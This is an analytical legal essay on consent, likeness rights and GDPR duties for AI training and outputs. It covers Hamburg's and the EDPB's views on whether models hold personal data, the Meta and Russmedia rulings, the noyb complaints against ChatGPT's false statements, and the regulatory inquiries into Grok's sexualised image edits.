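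Lim (2026), in *The Surprising Virtues of Heterogeneity*, proposes a single legal right covering both training and generation, limited to sensitive uses such as realistic impersonation. Nobody could use a person's voice, likeness or similar data for these purposes without her explicit opt-in. When an output closely resembled someone, the developer would have to prove either that it had not used her data or that it had permission. This would help people who cannot inspect the training data. It would help less when the likeness came from a photograph that a user attached, because the developer could truthfully show that it had never trained on her data. The rule would achieve little in that case unless it also counted the attached photograph as a use of her data.

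The greater problem with a single consent is that neither side can price uses nobody has imagined, and the company usually writes the form. The $750 that Scott Jacqmein accepted seems far less adequate once his avatar is selling products.

Asking for separate consent to outputs lets people decide with information they lacked at training. When a company wants an advertisement, the actor can consider the product, the script and the advertiser. The actors' union takes this approach, and Hutiri and colleagues favour controls at both stages for similar reasons. *Consent as Continuing Governance* cautions that a picture can have a complete record of its origin even if nobody had permission for the way it is used.

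The obvious objection to asking for consent to each output is the number of requests. Pistilli and Trevelin describe "consent fatigue", in which people faced with constant requests stop paying attention and agree to almost anything. An actor with an agent can consider each proposal, but a private person cannot answer thousands of strangers, and a stranger planning a degrading edit will not ask. People could answer many requests in advance by setting standing conditions, such as allowing parody and refusing advertising. These conditions protect someone only if the system recognises that person in the request and applies them.

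Controlling outputs also does not address some objections to training. One novelist interviewed by Kyi and colleagues did not much mind training on work she had sold, but worried that a model could one day write a convincing novel. Such a model could take away her livelihood even if it never imitated her. Permission for outputs can therefore supplement permission for training but cannot replace it.

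### Regulating depiction, or the developer's conduct

A different approach would ignore training and regulate only whether an output depicts someone without her permission. The best argument for it is that users can depict people who are not in the training data, so only a rule about depiction directly addresses the injury. Under this rule, the woman in Case 2 would not have to show how the image tool was trained. Freepik applies a similar test to supposedly invented people, based on whether someone could identify a real person in the picture, however the user made it.

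The American film and television contracts come close to this position in practice. They contain detailed rules on replicas, but the 2023 negotiations produced no right to refuse training. Under the 2026 contract, a producer that sells an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on performances must notify the performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, and meet to discuss the licence if asked. The union reserved the right to argue that training needs consent, so it did not choose this outcome on principle. Its separate contract for commercials bars the use of performers' data for training without their consent.

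A rule that covers only depiction would also neglect people whose pictures make harmful outputs possible but who do not appear in them. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) point out in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* that discussion of explicit material in training data has largely overlooked the people it shows, including sex workers. People whose photographs taught a model about bodies may strongly object to having contributed to a fake nude of somebody else, even though nobody could recognise them in it. Rules on depiction are still necessary, because only they cover edits of a photograph that a user attaches.

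Pistilli and Trevelin want companies to adopt protective defaults and regulators to make them demonstrate compliance, instead of expecting people to manage their privacy across thousands of services. Some Canadian provincial regulators hold that a developer cannot obtain valid consent to scraping, and the GDPR has always allowed grounds other than consent. Duties on developers protect people who were never asked for consent. Of these approaches, only duties offer much to the man in Case 3, since a developer can owe him a duty of care over accuracy.

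But replacing consent with duties would let regulators and companies decide what is good for people who have views of their own. Some would gladly agree to training, some would sell their permission, and others would refuse however careful the developer was. Nearly all the creative workers whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to ask their permission. Pistilli and Trevelin do not propose abolishing consent, and they praise Apple's health features, where users choose which data to share, with whom and for what purpose. Consent works well there, as it does for the audiobook, because the choice is narrow.

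The philosopher Catherine Flick suggests a way to combine the two stages. Drawing on Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, she treats informed consent as the waiver of an existing expectation. On this view, everyone is entitled to expect that companies will not imitate them without good reason, and consent waives that expectation for a particular purpose. The person who signs no longer has to set the limits. If a release does not mention advertisements, as in Case 1, the expectation against them still stands, and the company must go back and ask. Someone who has signed nothing keeps full protection. This is the most persuasive account of how the two stages should relate, although it leaves lawmakers to decide which expectations everyone should have.

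### When people in the same picture disagree

So far the argument has assumed that one person decides about her own picture. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often post photographs of others who are not tagged and may have no account on the site. The uploader can consent for herself but not for a friend in the photograph, and the site may have no way to identify that friend.

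If five friends appear in a photograph and four agree to training while the fifth refuses, a developer could follow the majority, mask the fifth person's face or leave the picture out. Leaving it out is usually the fairest choice, because the four lose almost nothing when a general-purpose model trains on one fewer picture. The choice is harder for paid work, since one refusal may cost the others a fee.

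Disagreements between people in the same photo are easier to settle at the output stage than in training. Training uses whole pictures, but a request to generate usually concerns particular people. If four of five friends consent and the fifth refuses, a system can decline to generate pictures of the fifth and still generate pictures of the others. The conflict returns only when someone asks for a picture of all five together.

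Young children cannot give valid consent, and the adults who decide for them may disagree. Herbold and colleagues note that the GDPR generally requires a parent's consent for a child under 16. Adobe's *Model release requirements* for its stock-picture library mention the risk that one parent will revoke the other's consent. Even if both parents agree, the child may disagree as an adult. A parent's permission for outputs could lapse when the child is old enough to decide, but training cannot easily be undone. Some limits should apply whether or not a parent consents. The 2026 actors' contract forbids producers from using a child's replica to show the child nude or in a simulated sexual scene.

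### Collective consent

Because individual consent is so often impractical, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues propose that groups decide. Their model is the citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and make recommendations. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200 of those willing to take part, so that the group resembles the population. A consent assembly would hear from companies and independent experts, deliberate, and then accept a use of data, refuse it or set conditions. It would pass on only recommendations with at least 75 per cent support. A new assembly would meet when the technology or the law changed.

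They illustrate this with an invented start-up that offers to pay websites for their users' photographs in order to train a generative model. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before such models were familiar. The assembly includes people who never used the sites, because they may appear in the photographs. The regulator also holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people. The members refuse, reasoning that users could not have had this technology in mind when they agreed.

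The researchers wrote the ending themselves, so it is not evidence of what a real assembly would decide. They cite better evidence that one could reach agreement, a study of real assemblies in which three quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90 per cent support.

It is harder to say whether an assembly's decision counts as consent. If 80 per cent of an assembly accepts training on family photographs, a woman in the other 20 per cent has not agreed, and neither has anyone who was never selected. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues share this concern, so they would hold separate assemblies for groups with particular vulnerabilities. They suggest that assembly decisions could enter the GDPR through industry codes of conduct, or eventually as a new legal ground alongside individual consent. The second suggestion is more candid because it treats the decision as democratic authorisation of data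 use, not as each person's agreement.

A citizens' assembly is a suitable way to decide about consent to AI training, because the question is much the same for millions of people and no developer can reach them all. It is less suitable for decisions about depicting a particular person, since a woman should decide for herself whether a stranger may put her face in an advertisement, no matter how many of her fellow citizens would allow it.

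Lim suggests a voluntary alternative modelled on the societies that license music for composers. Such a body could license its members' voices and likenesses, audit models and bring lawsuits that few performers could afford alone. Unlike an assembly's decision, its licences would bind only its members, so they would not help the woman in Case 2 unless private individuals joined too. The actors' union instead negotiates the minimum terms on which any producer may use a replica, and the performer still decides whether to agree to each use.

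## The GDPR: does unlawful training affect later use of the model?

Most people whose photographs or words end up in a training dataset never agreed to it, but the GDPR does not always require a developer to get their consent. It sets out six legal bases for processing personal data, which includes collecting and storing it: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. The EDPB stresses that the GDPR does not rank these bases, so consent is not the default. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must choose a basis and be able to justify the choice.

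Developers who scrape the web mostly choose legitimate interests as their legal basis. A company that has copied billions of pages does not know whose data it holds and has no practical way to ask those people for consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board adopted in July, notes that private companies often use this basis. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the draft as effectively ruling out consent.

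The person gets a right to object instead of a right to refuse. She has to give reasons that relate to her own situation, and the developer may carry on if it can show compelling grounds that override hers. She also has to know about the training, and a scraper may not have to tell people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns companies not to rely on this exception routinely.

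A developer that relied on legitimate interests rather than consent has no permission that could extend to the model's outputs. But if it did not meet the conditions for using that basis, it may have trained the model unlawfully, and the breach might affect all later use of the model.

### The legitimate-interests test

A controller must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest.

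Most developers can easily meet the first condition. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB accepts that building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. Necessity is harder to show, because it requires that no less intrusive method would work as well. If a developer could achieve its aim with a model trained on no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. The amount of data also matters, since a developer that needs some photographs of people may not need all of them.

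Most of the argument is about the balance. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how private the data is, how much of it the developer processes, how many people it concerns, whether they include children, and what may happen to them as a result. It considers scraping particularly risky because scrapers collect so much data indiscriminately, which may make people feel watched and censor themselves. The possible consequences include what users may later do with the model. For generative models, regulators may ask whether the company has limited harmful uses such as deepfakes and fraud. Harmful outputs can thus count against the training, and a developer that collects millions of faces has a weaker case for doing so if it does nothing to prevent fake nudes.

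The balance depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include whether the person published the data herself, what privacy settings the site offered, whether she has any relationship with the developer, what the model might do, and whether she knows the data is online. A line in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, refer to what someone can expect when the controller collects the data. For a scraper, that is arguably the day it copies the page. A woman who posted a photograph in 2012 could not have expected image generators, but a developer that scraped it in 2025 might argue that by then she could. That argument is weak if she had forgotten the photograph was online.

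A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards to change the result. The EDPB's examples include letting people opt out without giving a reason, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, replacing real names with invented ones, and using filters to stop a model from generating personal data. These safeguards count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

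Paragraph 89 of the EDPB's opinion distinguishes two groups of people a model may affect when it is used. Some have personal data in the training set, and the model may reveal it. Others have personal data that somebody supplies or processes when using the model, for example by pasting a colleague's medical letter into a chatbot. Where a model affects both groups, regulators should consider the risks to each separately, because a company that protects the people in its training data well may still do nothing to protect the colleague.

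### The Cologne decision on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta in May 2025. Meta planned to start training on its users' public posts on 27 May, and the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court for a temporary injunction. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing an AI product. The court refused the injunction on 23 May.

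The judges accepted the interest as legitimate. They found that the training needed large amounts of data, which nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive method would work equally well, as heise's *Urgent decision* reports. Mondaq lists the facts that favoured Meta when the court balanced the interests. Meta used only posts that adults had chosen to make public, and it removed details such as addresses and number plates. It had announced the plan in 2024 and told users they could object. The court reached its decision even though the posts might include sensitive data and information about children.

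The decision is a limited precedent. Digital Policy Alert describes it as a preliminary review, which is usual for an injunction. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which finds the reasoning convincing, notes that the ruling concerns data Meta had collected from its own users. A developer that scrapes other companies' sites has no such relationship with the people whose data it collects, and cannot send them all a notice with a link to an objection form. The date of the notice also seems to have mattered. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had planned to bar the use of German users' data for at least three months, as Taylor Wessing reported at the time, but told the court that Meta could lawfully use posts published after mid-2024. Those users could have learned of Meta's plan before they posted.

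The court also ruled four days before training was due to begin, so it could consider the outputs that people feared but no actual outputs. Its decision therefore does not establish that any particular later use of the model is lawful.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to write the developers' position into the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The package would have added Article 88c to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, replied in a joint opinion (2026) that this was unnecessary because companies could already do so in some cases.

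In April 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the article in a draft compromise. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the rejection as final. But the article returned under a new number, Article 88 bis, in the negotiating position that the governments agreed on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

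Observers disagree about how much the new article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes the balancing test, and that the Council's text confirms the right to object. The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, contends in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, and that the added safeguards merely restate existing duties. noyb is right about the safeguards, but Cornelißen has the better reading of the balancing test, because a provision that invokes legitimate interests brings in the conditions attached to them. The more realistic part of noyb's worry is that regulators and courts might well treat such an article as a signal to find for the developer in most cases.

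The Council's position also covers special categories of data, such as health information, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. Such data could remain in a training set only as an incidental residue. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

None of this was law in early December 2026. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission can start only after that. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's GDPR provisions, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and in October Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the parliamentary camps as still far apart. If the article passes, regulators will probably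 find fewer models unlawful for lack of a legal basis, but they will still have to decide what happens to the models they do find unlawful.

### Does a finished model contain personal data?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, a company needs no legal basis to store and run it, even if the developer broke the law in training it. The effect of unlawful training therefore depends mainly on whether weights can contain personal data.

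The EDPB's answer is that it depends on the model. Models that a developer has designed to provide information about people in the training data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular voice, can never be anonymous. For other models, the board sets two conditions, and the likelihood of either going wrong must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- Nobody can extract personal data about people in the training data from the model itself.
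- Nobody can obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The test takes into account every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more than a model that a few employees use on an internal network. The developer should test the model against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which somebody tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Passing shows only that the model resists the attacks tried. The developer also has to document all this. If a regulator cannot confirm the claim of anonymity from the documents, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to show that it complies with the law.

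These conditions are hard for an image model to meet. The Stable Diffusion versions that Verma and colleagues studied can depict Johnny Depp from his name alone. Such an image relates to a person in the training data and takes no skill to obtain. Since the likelihood must be insignificant for everyone in the data, a model that can depict a few hundred celebrities does not meet the conditions, even if it has retained nothing about the millions of other people in its training pictures.

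Five months earlier, Hamburg's regulator had reached the opposite conclusion about language models in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024). Its first thesis was that merely storing such a model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model stores no personal data (poklaszlo, *Do large language models store personal data?*, 2024). The regulator argued that the trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). The weights are numbers, with no row that lists a person's name beside their date of birth. Under the regulator's view, people could still ask whoever provides or operates a chatbot to disclose, correct or delete information in its inputs and outputs. But if the model itself contains no personal data, a breach of the GDPR during training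 cannot make possession of the model unlawful.

There are good arguments that a model can itself contain personal data. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that statistical relationships in a model's weights may yield personal data, accurate or not. The Swiss law firm Vischer treats the prompt as what identifies the person, so a model holds personal data for a given application if its users are reasonably likely to enter a prompt that brings the data out. When it opened a consultation on AI models, Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), observed that they can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. That is hard to explain if the models do not contain the information in some form.

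Hamburg's argument is strongest for the great majority of people in a dataset, about whom no prompt will retrieve anything, and weakest for the small files people share to generate pictures of one woman. Such a file is made to produce her face, so the association with her is about as direct and targeted as it could be. Vischer's approach handles both situations better than a general rule, because the result depends on who can get what out of which model. The EDPB's opinion rejects Hamburg's reasoning as a general rule but accepts that a particular model may be anonymous.

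The EDPB has since moved closer to Vischer's view that context matters. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft from July, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice and is due to replace the 2014 guidance on which the opinion on AI models partly relies. A business that can access a model only through a filtered service might then have a better claim that the model is anonymous for it than the developer that holds the weights. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission wanted to go further and change the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the Council has kept the existing definition.

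### What follows when the training was unlawful

A regulator that finds a breach can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the developer cannot separate that data from the rest, the regulator may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Erasing a model is the most drastic option and has to be proportionate, so the regulator should consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible, including whether the developer could retrain the model instead. Techniques for removing one person's influence from a finished model are still imperfect. People whose data the developer processed unlawfully can also ask for its deletion, and a regulator may order deletion even if nobody has asked.

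Without such an order, the effect on later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it. The EDPB considers three situations, all assuming that the developer had no valid legal basis for the training.

**The same company trains and uses a model that retains personal data.** An order to delete the data would in principle also prevent the company from using it later. Without an order, the regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it when those interests are weighed against people's rights, because people may face greater risks and are unlikely to expect a company to go on using data that it processed unlawfully.

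Paragraph 122 also raises the question of whether training and use serve separate purposes. If they do, they are separate processing activities, and each needs its own legal basis. If they form one activity with one purpose, it is hard to see how the use could be lawful when the training was not. The EDPB leaves this open too. A developer whose training may have been unlawful has reason to argue that the two are separate, but then a valid basis for training would not cover use. The developer also cannot train first and find a purpose later, because the EDPB expects it to explain during development what type of model it is building, what the model should be able to do, and whether it intends to sell the model.

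**If another company uses a model that retains personal data,** it is responsible for its own processing and cannot simply point to the developer. Before using the model, it should make an appropriate check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully to build it. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and check more thoroughly when the risks to people in the training data are greater. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive. If the second company relies on legitimate interests, its balancing test must also take the developer's breach into account, although filters that prevent the model from disclosing personal data may count in its favour.

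This duty could be demanding for the many businesses that build products on models they did not train, because few of them can inspect the training dataset. It is more realistic to expect them not to ignore warning signs, such as a published finding against the developer. The EDPB's emphasis on such findings suggests that this is what the board has in mind.

**If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it**, and the company running it can show that doing so involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect that use. The regulator can still act against the developer over the training. If users later enter personal data, the GDPR applies to that data and the company needs a legal basis for processing it, but the unlawful training does not affect whether it has one.

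This last rule is uncomfortable because a developer could take data unlawfully, anonymise the model and keep most of the benefit, subject to whatever penalty the regulator imposes for the training. The justification is that data protection law guards against risks to people from the use of their data, and a model that reveals nothing about anyone no longer poses that kind of risk. This will not satisfy a person who objected to their data being used for training at all. National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

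### The actor and the holiday photographs

In Case 1 the company has a release from the actor, so its training was probably lawful. If it trained the model to reproduce her, the model cannot be anonymous, and using it to make an advertisement with her face and voice processes her personal data. Both the company and its customer may be controllers for that use, and any controller needs a legal basis for it.

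The release does not provide a legal basis for the advertisement. Consent under the GDPR must be specific, and the release does not mention advertisements. If the company treats the release as a contract, it would have to show that the advertisement was necessary to perform it, which is difficult when the contract does not provide for advertising. The customer might claim a legitimate interest in promoting its product, but it could have asked the actor or hired somebody else, and the actor had little reason to expect that a business she had never dealt with would show her recommending something. The advertisement is therefore probably unlawful under the GDPR, even though the training was lawful.

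Both businesses would be in a worse position if her consent to training were invalid, for example because the company had misled her about the model's purpose. The company would then be using a model it had trained unlawfully. Its customer would have to show that it had made an appropriate check. That is a light burden when the training data comes from a single actor, because the customer could have asked for her release and seen that she had not agreed to advertisements.

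In Case 2 the developer would rely on legitimate interests for scraping the holiday photographs, and the result is uncertain. It helps the developer that the woman put the pictures on the open web herself. But she had no relationship with the developer, and she had neither the notice nor the chance to object that the Cologne court counted in Meta's favour. If the developer ignored a rule against crawling in the site's robots.txt file, the case against the scraping would be considerably stronger.

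If a regulator found the scraping unlawful, that alone would not make the stranger's edit unlawful, because the edit takes her features from the uploaded photograph, not from the training data. She belongs to both groups in paragraph 89, so a regulator should assess the risk from the scraping and the risk from the edit separately. By the same reasoning, even if she had agreed to the training, the company running the image tool would need a separate legal basis for processing the uploaded photograph.

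An order to erase the model would stop this tool from producing degrading edits, but the stranger could use another tool on the photograph. The edit may be more useful to her as evidence about the training. If the developer released the model without any protection against such edits, a regulator can take that into account when deciding whether the developer's interests outweighed those of the people whose pictures it scraped.

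## The GDPR: rights of a person who appears in an output

A person can challenge an output under the GDPR if it is personal data about her and someone is responsible for it as a controller. Under the EDPB's opinion on AI models, unlawful training may affect whether a company can lawfully use the model later. But a person does not have to prove anything about the training to challenge a picture or sentence about her.

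### When an output is personal data

False information about a person can still be personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, which would make no sense if inaccurate data fell outside the law. Woods (2025) points out in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the EU's Court of Justice applied the same reasoning when it treated a false claim about a woman's sex life as sensitive data about her.

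An edited photograph that shows a real woman somewhere she has never been is therefore information about her if somebody can recognise her. The photograph doesn't need to include her name, because colleagues or neighbours can often recognise her by her face. Despite its view of the weights, Hamburg's regulator accepts that people have rights over a chatbot's outputs.

A synthetic face that resembles nobody in particular is not personal data, even if the model learned to draw faces from millions of real ones. It can become personal data depending on how people use it. For example, a user might ask for a portrait of a private man by name, get an invented face, and post it under his name. The post would then contain false information about his appearance. An accidental resemblance is harder to classify, but the picture probably becomes personal data once viewers take it for the real person.

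The GDPR does not protect the dead, so the family of a late singer would need another law to stop an imitation of his voice.

### Who answers for an output

The user chooses the person and what the picture will show. The company running the service chooses the model, the safeguards, what to store and how to make money. Each decides part of what happens to the depicted person's data, so both can be controllers of the same output, with different degrees of responsibility.

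The company may reply that it only follows its users' instructions, which would make it a processor, a business that handles data on a controller's behalf and has lighter duties. This argument is reasonable when a hospital buys access to a chatbot for drafting letters. It is weaker for a consumer service whose operator writes the terms and may reuse what people upload. A developer that publishes its model's weights and has no part in later use has the strongest argument that it is not a controller of outputs, although it remains the controller of its own training. The person depicted may then be able to pursue only the user.

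The GDPR does not apply to users acting as private individuals in a purely personal or household activity, such as putting a friend's face on a birthday card. The exemption ends when the user publishes to an unlimited audience. In the *Lindqvist* case (2003), the Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish woman who had put details of her fellow parish volunteers on a public web page. A picture sent to a small group of friends is probably exempt, and one posted on an open social media account is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a picture shared with a group of several hundred people.

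The GDPR's household exemption protects individuals, but under the recitals the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A user who makes a picture in private may therefore have no duties under the GDPR, while the company whose tool generated it has many.

### Publishing data about somebody else

In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice considered the responsibilities of companies that publish what their users supply. The case did not involve AI. In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her telephone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already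 copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then found for the company, ruling that it merely hosted what users published. A further appeal led to the reference to the Court of Justice.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator of an online marketplace is a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying these advertisements. The EU rule that shields hosting services from liability for their users' content does not exempt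 the operator from these duties.

The GDPR's special categories of sensitive data include information about health and sex life. A photograph of a face or a holiday picture does not automatically belong in these categories. An edit that makes a woman appear naked or sexually available probably does, because the Court was concerned with what the advertisement implied about the woman. Woods considers non-consensual intimate images a clear example. A woman who posted the original photograph has not made this information public herself, since the photograph showed nothing of the kind.

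The ruling should not be extended to every chatbot. Woods notes that the Court relied on particular features of Russmedia's business, including anonymous advertising and terms that let it copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes. Many platforms have similar terms, but the judgment leaves unclear how many of these features a court must find. The duty to check in advance also arose because the data was sensitive. The Court stated that such checks are not general monitoring, which EU law forbids governments to impose on platforms, but did not explain how a company could find sensitive posts without scanning them all.

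An AI service that both generates and publishes a picture is in a weaker legal position than Russmedia was, because Russmedia's marketplace only received finished photographs from a stranger. If a marketplace must check for the depicted person's consent, it is difficult to see why a company that makes a sexualised picture and posts it on its own platform should have to do less. This is an inference from the judgment, which does not decide the point.

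### Finding out what a company holds

The right of access lets a person ask a company whether it is processing her data and obtain a copy. She can also ask why the company is using the data, who has received it, and for any available information about where it came from. The company normally has a month to reply.

This works reasonably well for material a service stores, such as uploaded photographs, users' requests and saved outputs. The woman may have to help the company find the edit, for example with the original photograph or a link to the edit. The GDPR does not require a company to gather extra information just to identify somebody, and searching every stored picture for her face would mean analysing everyone else's. If the company does find the edit, the information about its source may lead to the user who requested it. The company would probably resist naming him, because her access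 must not harm other people's rights.

The right of access is much less useful against the model itself, because the company cannot search the weights for a name. It could type the name into the chatbot, but the answer may differ each time, and a harmless answer today does not show what the chatbot told somebody last week. People who find a damaging answer should therefore keep a copy.

### False statements and the ChatGPT complaints

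Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, a controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purpose of the processing. Individuals have a matching right to rectification. Because the principle refers to purpose, AI companies can argue that a language model produces likely text and was never meant to be a reference work, and that they warn users about mistakes.

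That argument is somewhat persuasive for fiction, since someone who asks for a comic story about a cabinet minister does not expect accurate dates. It is weak when a user asks who somebody is and gets a confident answer. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that users are likely to take such answers as accurate, and that warnings help with transparency but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

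The privacy group noyb has tested the point with two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said it could only block data on certain prompts, such as his name, which would have blocked everything else about him too. He also complained that OpenAI had not properly answered his access request. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025.

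That month noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The chatbot told him that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

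By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. This change gave Holmen most of what he needed before any regulator ruled, although noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model. It probably was not stored there as a statement. A model can generate such a story anew from a name, a town and the patterns of crime reporting, so there may be no single error to correct. The right to rectification is easier to apply to the service as a whole. The company can have the service search for reliable sources or refuse to answer, or it can train the model to respond that it does not know. The law can require a result and let the company choose the method.

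The first complaint is harder to resolve with OpenAI's approach. Blocking a name stops true statements about a person as well as the false one, and a public figure who asks for a correction may reasonably still want people to be able to read about him.

### Erasure and objection

A person can demand erasure if the company processed her data unlawfully, no longer needs it, or relied on consent that she has withdrawn. The company must then delete the edited picture, the uploaded photograph and any copies it controls. If it made the picture public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants copies and links removed. This right does not apply where freedom of expression requires keeping the data, so a politician cannot use it to remove every unflattering satire. A person can also ask the company to store disputed data without otherwise using it while it checks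 whether the data is accurate.

The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) contrast this with new rules in the United States and Britain that require platforms to remove sexualised deepfakes within 48 hours. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material, and connected 50 members with it, 46 of them women. That count includes search results that may remain after the content is gone, or may never have led to any. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, sites placed a link to an image-generating tool on a page with the member's biography or portrait. The researchers argue that much of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, where a right to erasure does little because the operator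 can ignore it.

The right to object is better suited to preventing future images. It applies to outputs as well as training, wherever the company relies on legitimate interests. A woman already targeted with degrading edits has an obvious reason to object, and she can do so even if the developer never trained on her photographs. The company would struggle to name a compelling ground for making more such edits, though it could find one for answering factual questions about a minister's voting record. To honour her objection, the company has to recognise her in future requests, so how well the right protects her depends on the quality of its filters.

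### The inquiries into Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available on the social network X. Vergnolle (2026) describes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* how, in late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok alter photographs of real people with a short text request. It edited photos of children to undress them and put them in sexualised positions. Vergnolle, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* stresses that the tool worked from ordinary photos people had posted online.

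Several regulators responded in early 2026. In January, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February, the Irish Data Protection Commission and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began data protection inquiries. The Irish commission is examining, among other things, whether X had a legal basis for processing people's images, designed protections into the service and assessed the risks beforehand. Canada's privacy regulator has made a separate finding on Grok.

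The data protection inquiries are the most relevant to consent because they concern the company's duties to each person depicted. The Commission is investigating how X manages risks across the platform, and a finding against X would not by itself get any one woman's picture removed. In December 2026, Vergnolle was still calling the investigation a critical stress test and asking whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

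Some evidence supports the second view. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images remained on the Grok platform despite xAI's earlier promises. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026) reports that in July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to order xAI to build permanent safeguards against sexualised images of her. The order she wants is aimed at future outputs, as is an objection under the GDPR.

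Regulators sometimes get companies to change their practices by asking. In October the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) describes how X stopped training on information about third parties that its AI agent had gathered. This was a quick result for people who may never have used the agent, but it concerns training data and would not prevent others from uploading those people's photographs.

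### The AI Act's rules on depictions

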